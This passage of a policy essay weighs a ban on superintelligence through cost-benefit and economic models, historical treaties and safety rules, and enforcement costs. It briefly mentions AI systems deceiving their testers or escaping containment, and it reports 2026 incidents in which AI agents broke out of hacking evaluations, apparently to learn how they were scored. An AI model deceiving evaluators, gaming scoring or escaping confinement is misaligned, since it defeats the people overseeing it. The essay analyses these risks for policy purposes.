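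These two break-even points are the same for any q above zero, because q multiplies every value in the comparison. A sceptic who puts q at 1 per cent and a believer who puts it at 90 per cent could agree on the best policy if they agreed about how companies behave. They disagree once they include the fixed cost, which does not shrink as q falls.

If the chance that the system is safe were 95 per cent, building at once would be worth 45 and would pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but learning first would be worth 85.5. With these gains and losses, nobody should build without learning first unless the chance of safety is above 99 per cent.

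The example favours learning first because it assumes that the tests are always right. If they pass every safe system but also 5 per cent of unsafe ones, the value of learning first falls from 72 to 63. If they pass 40 per cent of unsafe ones, it falls to zero, and above that rate a permanent ban is better. A system that could deceive its testers might produce an error rate that high.

### The circularity of "until proven safe"

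If safety research means building and testing large parts of a superintelligence, as Ball believes, then a ban that forbids this work until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe would prevent them from ever getting the evidence they need to agree. This problem is separate from the monopoly he fears. In the worked example, the chance of learning would fall to zero, and the conditional prohibition would be worth no more than the permanent ban.

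The second condition could also keep the ban in place. Thezvi cites polling from the statement's organisers in which 64 per cent of people agreed with the prohibition and 5 per cent supported the status quo. One reader of his newsletter asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to stop AI more or less forever.

Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, but he doesn't think proof is the right standard. He argues that people should reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most things, because not building superintelligence also has large costs. The statement allows that reading, since it calls for a consensus and never mentions proof. But scientists would still need evidence, and the statement does not describe what evidence would satisfy them.

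Another participant in the same exchange argued that developers can show that something is safe before they build it. Engineers can do this with bridges because they have a theory that predicts how a bridge will behave from the properties of its steel. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Researchers can still learn a good deal from existing models, and an outcome ban would leave them free to do so. MIRI's draft treaty would let people study existing models, but not train more capable ones to test whether the same safety methods still worked. Ball's objection is therefore much stronger against a precursor ban.

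Biologists once found a way out of a similar circle. In 1974 leading scientists called for a voluntary moratorium on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results would be dangerous. The following year they replaced it with rules that matched the precautions to the suspected risk. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the National Institutes of Health then did one of the worrying experiments in a maximum-containment laboratory to test the danger. They put a mouse virus's DNA into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself, and the government relaxed its rules over the next few years.

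The moratorium allowed the experiments that could end it. A ban on superintelligence could do the same by specifying which experiments remain legal and who may do them. That would require the authorized group of researchers whose power Ball fears. It would also require a laboratory that can contain the system being tested, and a superintelligence might be able to talk or hack its way out.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the circle by looking to smarter researchers for safety. On their book's website, they argue that a monitoring regime can't last forever. They expect that researchers would eventually find much more efficient ways to build AI, or that somebody would get round the ban, and they think a permanent ban would probably require draconian control over people's thoughts and activities. They would prefer to use the time during a ban to raise human intelligence through biotechnology, until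 researchers are good enough to build a superintelligence safely on the first attempt. This might take decades, and nobody knows whether it would work.

They also see a danger in the research that Ball wants to protect. Scientists would probably understand today's models well enough to build far more efficient ones long before they understood them well enough to make them safe. If that is right, the example above is wrong to treat learning as harmless, because each step towards meeting the condition also makes the ban easier to break.

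Some advocates go further and defend a ban with no mechanism for lifting it. They argue that no ban is truly permanent, because politicians can always repeal one, usually once there is scientific consensus and popular support. They want a ban about as hard to overturn as those on human cloning or ozone-depleting chemicals. If people never become confident enough to lift it, they say, that is a reason to have it, because it suggests the problem was too hard to solve.

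That last step fails if Ball is right. A ban might stay in force because superintelligence is too dangerous to build, or because the ban prevented anyone from finding out whether it is, and people living under it could not easily tell which. The same advocates concede that a ban might outlast a real consensus, citing nuclear power and drug approval as possible examples. They accept this because one of them thinks the delay would have to be very long to outweigh even a 1 per cent increase in the risk of extinction.

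### How hard a ban is to lift

American states have tried conditional bans on nuclear power. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Nearly fifty years later the condition had still not been met, and utilities and reactor designers could do nothing about it because the decision belonged to Washington. The statement on superintelligence has the same weakness for developers, since a company could do everything asked of it and still fail to persuade the public.

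Wisconsin passed a similar law in 1983. Its legislators repealed it in 2016, although the country still had no permanent site for nuclear waste. The repeal supports advocates who say a ban doesn't need a lifting mechanism because legislators can change their minds, but it took 33 years. The delay probably did little damage, because few companies wanted to build reactors in Wisconsin during those decades.

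A ban on superintelligence might be easier to lift than these laws, because some of the richest companies would lobby against it from the start. It might also be harder, because a politician who voted to legalise something experts once said could kill everyone would take a much larger personal risk than the officials who could have relaxed the supersonic speed limit.

Even if the ban eventually ends, delay reduces the value of learning first. In the worked example, that value falls from 72 to about 34 if the wait lasts eight periods instead of one. The size of the drop depends on the discount factor. Someone who values a benefit one period from now at 0.99 of the same benefit today would lose little by waiting, since the value after eight periods would still be about 74.

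### Models in which waiting pays

The two-period example leaves out how quickly people learn and what else happens in the meantime. Several economists and philosophers have built fuller models, and their advice differs mainly because they make different assumptions about those two things.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a technology that raises productivity in many industries but might prove harmful. If it does, some industries that have adopted it may be unable to stop using it. People become more confident that the technology is safe the longer it goes without a disaster, so the best policy in the model is to let it spread slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly.

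Years without a disaster increase confidence that a technology is safe. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous and that, if it is, a disaster would occur at a rate of 25 per cent a year. After four years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to about 8 per cent. In the basic version of the model, people learn at the same rate no matter how few industries use the technology, so a total ban would not reduce what they learn. Ball's complaint is that it would. The model also assumes that society survives the disaster and can respond to it.

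The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* made the danger widely known, is less willing to wait in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of people alive now, all of whom will eventually die if nobody builds superintelligence. If the average person has 40 years left, and a safe superintelligence would extend that to 1,400 years, then building it increases life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills them is below about 97 per cent.

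Bostrom then accounts for safety research that lowers the risk over time. For many values of the inputs, the best plan is to move quickly until the system is nearly ready, then pause briefly before fully deploying it, because researchers would then have the real system to study. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A ban passed years before anyone can build superintelligence would impose the pause too early, before researchers had that system.

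His result depends on very large gains in lifespan and on leaving out future generations. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live, and estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Someone who accepts that calculation can tolerate a ban lasting centuries, if it is eventually lifted and reduces the risk.

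The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the value of each month of delay. His model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, three companies racing each other finish this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same pace for all three to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 per cent. They would continue safety research but use only 0.06 per cent of their computing power for research into more capable systems, instead of 50 per cent.

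The gap arises because a company that arrives early has a better chance of winning the market but bears only a third of the extra danger its speed creates. Gan expresses this as the reduction in danger a company would require before accepting one more month of delay. A racing company would require an 8.3 per cent reduction in the total hazard, which is the danger added up over the whole period. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 per cent is enough.

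In Gan's model, companies gain from waiting because safety knowledge builds up steadily. A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. If the learning rate is zero, waiting longer only adds exposure to dangerous systems, and companies would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following the common rule.

Gan's calibration also keeps the rate of learning constant, so researchers learn as much in a month from a weaker AI as from a stronger one. If Ball is right that people learn mainly from systems close to the dangerous one, they would learn less during an early halt than Gan's figures imply. The model also starts when AI can already automate the engineering, so it supports slowing down at that point but leaves open whether to stop years earlier.

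The 75 per cent starting risk came from a scenario by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, and Gan presents his results as an illustration. When he starts from a 25 per cent risk instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent. He assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists, and he counts only the companies' own stakes. Including customers and others who would benefit from better AI would strengthen the case for speed, while including everyone who would die in a catastrophe would strengthen the case for delay.

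### Models in which people refuse to wait, or refuse to build

Waiting has no value to a company or country whose rival will not wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals who could each deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes the whole prize if the system is safe, but both suffer the same catastrophe if it is not. More safety research would reduce the risk, but each rival assumes that if it holds back, the other will deploy.

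Let V be the prize, D the damage from the catastrophe, I the cost of deployment and s the chance that the system is safe. A player who deploys expects sV − (1 − s)D − I, and a player who waits expects −(1 − s)D. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so a player prefers to deploy whenever sV is greater than I, however large D is.

With an 80 per cent chance of safety, a catastrophe that costs 1,000 and a deployment cost of 10, each rival would deploy as soon as the prize passed 12.5. The winner would expect a loss unless the prize were above 262.5, and the two rivals together would expect one unless it were above 512.5. Tan calls the range in which a player deploys at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

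All of this assumes that a player who waits doesn't make the catastrophe any less likely. If one side's restraint slowed the other, D would no longer cancel out. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which players decide whether to race in the first place, and a severe enough catastrophe makes mutual restraint stable. A ban that bound both rivals would restore the option to wait. Tan explains why they might give up that option but leaves estimating its value to later research.

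Tan considers guaranteeing the loser part of the prize, a remedy with smaller drawbacks. With the numbers above, a share of about 49 per cent would be enough to make both rivals wait until deployment was good for them jointly.

Ordinary people may also want to stop AI even when its total benefits exceed its total harms. In Chen (2026), *Hedging the Singularity*, a typical household faces a small annual chance of a sudden leap in AI productivity. In the paper's example, the leap raises total consumption by half, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the owners of AI take so much that the household's consumption falls by a quarter. Otherwise, the household's consumption more than doubles. The household cannot insure itself because it cannot buy the shares of founders and early investors, who hold much of the valuable equity. It prefers to veto AI development, even though it would give up 1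 per cent of its consumption forever and the winners could in principle compensate the losers.

The household vetoes AI because it is extremely averse to risk, with a risk aversion of 10 on a standard scale. Leaving extinction aside, the gamble is as bad for such a household as a certain loss of about 14 per cent of its consumption. With a risk aversion of 4, the value Chen uses for most of the paper, the same gamble is as good as a certain gain of about 8 per cent, and the household would let development continue.

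Chen, who works at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper and explains their mistakes in a preface he wrote himself. He says the result about the veto is incorrect as written and holds only if the model excludes extinction. The model currently gives extinction zero utility and every possible life negative utility, so the household prefers extinction to survival, however rich it is.

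A government could remove the household's reason for a veto by promising to share the gains. In Chen's most extreme case, output grows tenfold but the household's consumption halves. A 30 per cent tax on the owners of AI, paid to households, would raise that consumption to three and a half times its original level, even if the government wasted about a quarter of the revenue. But the household would have to believe the promise before the leap, when the government had not yet collected any of the tax.

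The household in Chen's model also has to choose between allowing AI now and stopping it forever. It cannot wait a few years, see how the owners of AI behave, and then decide.

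## Whether a ban would create a false sense of security

The calculations about waiting assume that people make good use of the time a ban gives them. If the ban made them complacent instead, it could increase the risk of a disaster.

A ban could create a false sense of security in several ways. The public and officials might lower their guard. Governments might mistake an easy promise for a hard one. A country might cheat while its rivals trusted the treaty. Legislators might pass a ban and then lose interest in duller rules that would do more good.

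### Childproof caps

In 1972 the American government began requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other medicines. *The Lulling Effect*, a 1984 study by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, compared the trend in poisonings among children under five before and after the rule, allowing for changes in sales. If the caps worked, aspirin poisonings should have started to fall faster after 1972, but he found no significant change in the trend.

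Poisonings from painkillers, many of which were not yet required to have the new caps, rose from 1.1 per 1,000 young children in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980. Higher sales explained part of the increase, but 47 per cent of it remained unexplained. Viscusi concluded that the rule had done more harm than good and led to about 3,500 extra poisonings a year.

He thought parents had become less careful. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, a follow-up, he blamed the caps' poor results partly on parents who left them off the bottles. Precautions also tend to go together, so a parent who stops putting the aspirin on a high shelf will probably leave the other bottles within reach too.

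Wichita Liberty's blog post *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous* exaggerates the finding. It quotes Viscusi's conclusion and then claims that the rule killed 3,500 more children a year, but Viscusi was counting poisonings, which most children survive. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission recorded only 216 child deaths from poisoning of every kind in 1972.

By 1980 that number had fallen to 73, and by 2008 to 34. These are raw counts, and better medical treatment probably explains some of the fall. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the commission, tried to isolate the effect of the caps on prescription drugs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996), he estimated that they had cut deaths by 45 per cent and saved about 460 children since 1974. His employer enforces the rule, so he was not a neutral judge. But Viscusi's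 estimate is open to a more basic objection, because he attributed an increase he could not otherwise explain to careless parents. Other changes after 1972, including a greater willingness to report poisonings, could account for part of it.

The medical review *Paediatric poisoning fatalities* lists child-resistant caps among the most effective measures against child poisoning, although more than half of cases still involve medicines in compliant packaging. The caps mainly slow children down until an adult notices.

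Research on other safety measures is just as mixed. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used phone location data to compare American states and counties before and after they required masks. After the mandates, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more often, though the researchers could not tell whether infections rose or fell as a result. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea of risk compensation famous in 1975 by arguing that safer cars made drivers more reckless. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention, says his results have since been proven wrong.

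People do sometimes relax, then, but this is more likely to outweigh the benefit of a weak measure than a strong one. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe would be 10 per cent with no precautions, and that existing precautions, such as testing and safety research, halve it to 5 per cent. A weak ban that removed a tenth of the remaining risk would bring it down to 4.5 per cent. But if the ban led people to drop a fifth of their other precautions, the risk would be 5.4 per cent, higher than with no ban. The ban would do net harm if people dropped more than a ninth of their other precautions. A ban that halved the risk on its own would not do net harm in this example even if every other precaution lapsed.

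The danger is greatest with a weak ban that people think is strong. An outcome ban without inspectors fits that description, and some advocates promise a lot. Former Defence Secretary Des Browne, who argued for a ban in RUSI, calls prohibition "a sure-shot way" to keep humanity in control of AI. He would start with a ban in Britain, which could not stop anyone building superintelligence elsewhere, though he wants a coalition of states to follow.

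The comparison with medicine bottles is limited because millions of parents were already taking precautions they could drop, while most people now do nothing about superintelligence. The people who could relax are a few thousand safety researchers, officials and donors, who know the subject well and are less likely to be fooled. But their funding depends on politicians and executives who may know much less.

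### Treaties that ask for little

A treaty can also reassure people because everyone obeys it. In the early 1990s a group of scholars noticed that governments keep most of their international agreements, even with little threat of punishment. Abram and Antonia Chayes, leading members of the group, attributed most violations to vague wording, lack of means or changed circumstances. They recommended help and discussion instead of sanctions.

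Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that governments choose which treaties to sign. They compared the scholars to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75 per cent has harmed the school orchestras. She finds few wrong notes at concerts in her district or in one that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that her orchestras have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn.

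A treaty's depth is the equivalent of a piece's difficulty. It is how far the treaty requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues give the example of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut them, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts get bigger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

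They argue that many admired treaties were shallow. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, in 1972, froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States was not building any, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. The second would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. They also cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mostly formalized cuts that producers were already willing to make.

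Governments later tightened the ozone protocol repeatedly, until it required them to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals almost completely, so a shallow treaty can be a first step to a deep one. But the protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, the kind of enforcement Downs and colleagues thought deep treaties need.

An outcome ban on superintelligence would not require governments to change anything they do while nobody could build it. Every government would comply, and officials could point to a perfect record. If superintelligence then became possible, the same treaty would become one of the most demanding in history. Governments would suddenly have a strong reason to cheat, and the treaty's enforcement would be untested.

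Years of compliance with a ban that no one could break would not show whether governments would comply once they could. If there were a 50 per cent chance that a government would keep its promise once it could gain by breaking it, the chance would still be 50 per cent after twenty years without an opportunity to do so. Compliance is stronger evidence of sincerity when a government gives up more by complying, so a ban on precursors, which governments could break from the start, would be more informative. If an insincere government had a 10 per cent chance each year of cheating and being caught, twenty clean years would raise the probability that a government was sincere from 50 to about 89 per cent.

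Some people recommend banning superintelligence early because governments would not have to give up anything they can already do. That makes the ban easy to sign, but it also makes the signatures poor evidence that governments will comply once they can build it. Supporters could reasonably answer that an untested promise is still better than none, and some treaties against weapons that nobody had yet deployed have lasted for decades. But a government would be wrong to cut its spending on monitoring because of twenty years of perfect compliance if nobody could have built superintelligence during those years.

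### Cheating behind a treaty

Countries can also cheat on treaties that set real limits. Several did so under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which restricted warships. Downs and colleagues report that Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent heavier than announced, and that two American aircraft carriers weighed closer to 36,000 tons than the permitted 33,000. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about.

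The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention on a far larger scale. The treaty, signed in April 1972 and in force since March 1975, was the first to outlaw a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it provides for no inspections. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

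In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons programme. At about the same time, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Moscow decided to start a large new programme based on genetic engineering. From the mid-1970s, it ran much of this programme through Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 scientific institutes and factories that worked on such weapons for almost two decades. They employed tens of thousands of people, produced smallpox and anthrax as weapons, and altered some germs to resist antibiotics.

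In 1979 anthrax killed at least 64 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. A military biological facility stood just upwind of the affected neighbourhood, and Western governments became suspicious, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat for years.

The outside world learned the scale of the programme only from defectors. The first major defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, fled to Britain in October 1989, seventeen years after the treaty was signed. Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy director, followed in 1992, according to a University of Maryland presentation (2013). Britain and the United States protested after Pasechnik's revelations, and History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes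 how the Soviet leadership rebuffed them while debating the cover-up. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992.

It is harder to say how much of this the treaty caused. Nixon gave up American biological weapons more than two years before the treaty was signed, so it was not the reason he did so. The Soviet leaders may also have believed that the Americans were cheating. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes an American deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied that the United States had a secret programme, and may have strengthened that belief. Without a treaty, the Soviet Union would probably have built the weapons anyway, perhaps more openly. The treaty contributed to false security by letting other governments regard the matter as closed when they had no way to check.

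An AI treaty that contained only a promise could fail in the same way. The biological convention allows work with dangerous germs for peaceful purposes, which gave Biopreparat its cover story, and a laboratory working towards superintelligence could say that it was developing a medical assistant. But the largest AI training runs need data centres that use as much electricity as a small city, and these are much harder to disguise than a vaccine factory. MIRI's draft treaty provides for inspections of these data centres.

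Forbidden research on algorithms is harder to find. In the Soviet case, tens of thousands of people kept the secret well enough that the West was unsure for 17 years. A closed country that kept a few hundred AI researchers in one place might hide its work equally well.

### What a ban might displace

Legislators have limited time, and voters have limited patience with any one subject. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein showed in 2019 how a mild policy can reduce support for a stronger one. They asked Americans to imagine being policymakers deciding on a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could choose only whether to introduce the tax. Others could also adopt a "nudge", a rule that enrolled households in a green electricity plan unless they opted out, either with the tax or instead of it.

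In the first experiment, with 201 people, 70 per cent supported the tax when it was the only option, and 55 per cent did when the nudge was also available. The table shows how support for the tax changed in several of the experiments.

| Experiment | People in the experiment | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge available, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax alone or with green nudge | 201 | 70% | 55% |
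| Tax described as painful, green nudge | 802, half in this comparison | 45% | 26% |
| Tax described as painful, unrelated pensions nudge | 802, half in this comparison | 44% | 44% |
| Graduates of a public policy school | 641, half in this comparison | 76% | 59% |

The pensions nudge made no difference, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. They seem to have wanted to believe that the problem had a painless solution. The policy graduates, more than half of whom had worked on public policy, behaved in the same way. The effect varied in strength. In a group of 800 people, support fell from 72 to 63 per cent under the original description of the tax, a drop just short of conventional statistical significance. The average effect across all the climate experiments was 0.3 standard deviations, usually considered small to moderate. The choices were also hypothetical.

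A ban that "costs nothing" resembles the nudge. It is appealing because it promises to remove a frightening problem without hurting anyone, and someone who accepted that promise might see less need for expensive audits or legal liability. However, when Hagmann and his colleagues told people that the nudge would have only a small effect on emissions, 72 per cent supported the tax, compared with 60 per cent of those who heard about the nudge without this information. Support for the nudge hardly changed. Advocates might therefore not lose support for a ban by saying plainly that it would do little by itself.

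Another study seems at first to point the other way. Critics of the campaign against superintelligence often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, demanded that people "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. Participants read five news headlines about either AI catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, except for a control group that read none.

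The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result after correction for multiple tests. In the third experiment, which was larger, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

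These results do not conflict, because Hoes and Gilardi told people about a danger, while Hagmann and his colleagues offered them a solution. A warning gives people a reason to stay worried, which a ban might remove. Hoes and Gilardi's data therefore give little support to the claim that campaigning for a ban distracts from present harms. The climate experiments by Hagmann and his colleagues give some support to concerns about the period after a ban passes, although neither team tested a ban on AI.

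### The incidents of 2026

The July incident that Sanders cited when he announced his bill helps test what a ban would have done. OpenAI's agents escaped their confinement during an evaluation of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to share. METR's investigators reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

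An outcome ban that used the definition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* would not have applied to either case, because none of the systems involved met that definition. An official who saw the break-in as it happened would have had no power under the ban to intervene.

The Sanders-Casar bill would have done more if it had been in force. Its precursor rule covers the ability to hack into computers, so nobody could lawfully have developed these models. But officials would have had to find out that a model could hack, usually by letting it try, and both companies' accidents happened during such tests. A government laboratory that tested for forbidden skills would face the same danger, and might contain the models better or worse than OpenAI did.

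More ordinary rules would have addressed the incidents directly. A regulator could require companies to isolate hacking tests from the internet, watch the agents while they run, and report an escape within a day or two. These rules would be less satisfying to announce than a ban, but none requires a definition of superintelligence, and all would be useful even if superintelligence is impossible.

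If Congress had responded to the summer's events with only a ban on superintelligence, members could have told voters that they had acted, while companies remained as free as before to run badly isolated tests. This is the most plausible form of false security because it requires only that politicians prefer a dramatic law to a technical one, not that the public be foolish. The Sanders-Casar bill is less exposed to this criticism because it also creates a department to supervise existing systems. Dropping the department would leave the bill more exposed, and legislators who need votes often remove the expensive parts first.

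### How a ban could raise vigilance

Supporters can reply that a ban would make people more careful, because laws change what people regard as normal. When several European countries banned smoking in bars and workplaces, critics predicted that smokers would smoke more at home, around their children. Ute Mons and colleagues surveyed smokers in Ireland, France, Germany and the Netherlands and found that more of them forbade smoking at home after the bans than before. Attitudes to smoking were changing anyway, so the laws may not explain all of the increase, but smokers did not respond to the bans by allowing more smoking at home.

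The biological weapons treaty had a similar benefit despite the cheating. An outbreak of anthrax near a Soviet laboratory would have worried Western governments anyway, but the treaty gave diplomats grounds to demand an explanation, because the outbreak might have been evidence of a breach. A ban on superintelligence would likewise give employees a law to cite when they reported something alarming. At present, a researcher who reports that a company is trying to build superintelligence may only be repeating what the company says publicly.

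A ban can also fund monitoring. Inspectors, chip registers and testing laboratories would keep working whether or not the public was paying attention, and their staff would have a professional interest in finding problems. This is a good answer to the worry that a ban would make people complacent, but it undermines the claim that the ban is free. An outcome ban costs almost nothing only if it employs nobody to keep watch, since monitoring requires a budget and puts burdens on companies. Even paid inspectors can look in the wrong place, for example if they rely on an outdated compute threshold.

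Researchers could settle some of this fairly cheaply by repeating the carbon tax experiment with AI policies. They would ask one group whether it supports mandatory audits and incident reporting, and ask another group the same question after offering it a ban on superintelligence. They could also offer a third group the ban and tell it that the ban would not affect any system that exists today. To detect a fall in support from 60 to 50 per cent reliably, they would need about 390 people in each group, more than in most of the carbon tax comparisons. If support for audits and reporting did not fall in either group offered the ban, the crowding-out argument would be much weaker. Congressional staff would be a better sample than the public, though harder to recruit.

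Opinions about hypothetical choices can't show what legislators will do after a real vote. To find out, researchers would need at least one country to pass a ban while others did not. They could then compare the countries' spending on AI testing, number of inspectors, and speed of incident reporting by companies, before and after the ban. A larger rise in the country with the ban would support the claim that bans increase vigilance. Because a frightening incident might cause both the ban and the extra spending, researchers would have to choose countries that had reacted similarly to incidents before the ban.

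Hidden violations need a different test, since a clean record can mean either that nobody is cheating or that the cheating goes undetected. Governments could ask a trusted team to conceal a small cluster of chips or a forbidden training run, and see whether the inspectors found it. A year without reported violations would be reassuring if inspectors found nine out of ten of these decoys, but not if they found only one. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to test, so its signatories could not judge how much the absence of reported violations meant.

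## Whether a later ban would cost more

The costs described so far show that an early ban is not free. Supporters can accept this and still argue that the ban should be compared with banning superintelligence later or never, both of which they think would cost more. They expect companies, workers and investors to fight a ban harder once more of their income depends on AI. They also expect enforcement to intrude on more people once dangerous training needs less hardware. And they argue that nobody knows at what level of capability the danger begins, so a government that waits for proof may wait too long.

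### Money that depends on AI

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) reported that OpenAI, which calculates revenue differently, was on pace for more than $40 billion a year by August, roughly double its rate at the end of 2025. But OpenAI's annual pace was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

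Other people now depend on this income. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, and Oracle and Nvidia rely on it as a major customer. Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September. Anthropic has since raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever, so ordinary savers and pension funds can now own part of it.

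Most of this revenue comes from existing products, which an outcome ban would not affect. A precursor ban would face much stronger opposition, because the companies expect to pay for their commitments by selling better models. Investors who value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, 25 times its annualised revenue, are counting on its future products.

Some of the money has gone into politics. Leading the Future, a funding network that wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms, including $8 million to defeat the author of New York's AI law in a congressional primary. However, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million and that 10 of its 17 candidates won. Dario Amodei of Anthropic helps fund Public First. By election day, two-thirds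 of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the industry's political groups changing tactics after a backlash in both parties.

Public worry has therefore grown alongside commercial interest, and it isn't clear which will grow faster. But both networks promote AI, and Public First wants regulation rather than a ban, so neither looks likely to fund a campaign for one.

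A ban can arrive slowly once an industry exists, as it did with asbestos. Doctors had known for decades that the fibres killed people when the Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban because the agency had not shown that it was the least burdensome remedy. The agency did not ban the last type still in use until 2024. The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals went much faster because their producers had substitutes to sell.

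### Enforcement when training gets cheaper

Yudkowsky and Soares warn on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* that if people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, the measures needed to prevent superintelligence would become onerous and fail sooner. Their index page, *Chapter 13*, gives "By acting soon" as the answer to how anyone could stop everyone without installing spyware on every computer.

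A rough calculation shows that within five years a ban could burden many more organisations than it would today. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A training run of 10^25 operations would therefore need about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, which takes a large data centre. If training efficiency triples every year, training an equally capable model in the same time will take about 36 chips after four years and 12 after five. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, so by the fifth year the limit would have to be lowered to catch such a run, and inspectors would have to visit universities, hospitals and small firms.

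The danger may begin far above what a 10^25 run produces today. If reaching that level takes a thousand times as much computing, the same point arrives about six years later. Either way, a later ban could not take back algorithms already published.

This step supports an early ban only if the ban restricts research that makes training cheaper. An outcome ban passed tomorrow would not slow that research, so governments would have to restrict it now to keep enforcement simple. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a law against publishing clever new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all corporations. But such a law would be among the most wasteful parts of a ban if superintelligence proved impossible, because cheaper training also helps people who build medical and scientific models.

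### The unknown threshold

In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, on the same website, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a chimpanzee's brain is very similar to a human's but about a quarter of the size. Nobody could have predicted from comparing the two that humans would walk on the moon. AI engineers similarly can't predict what a new model will be able to do until they run it, and a model might become able to automate AI research inside a lab without public warning.

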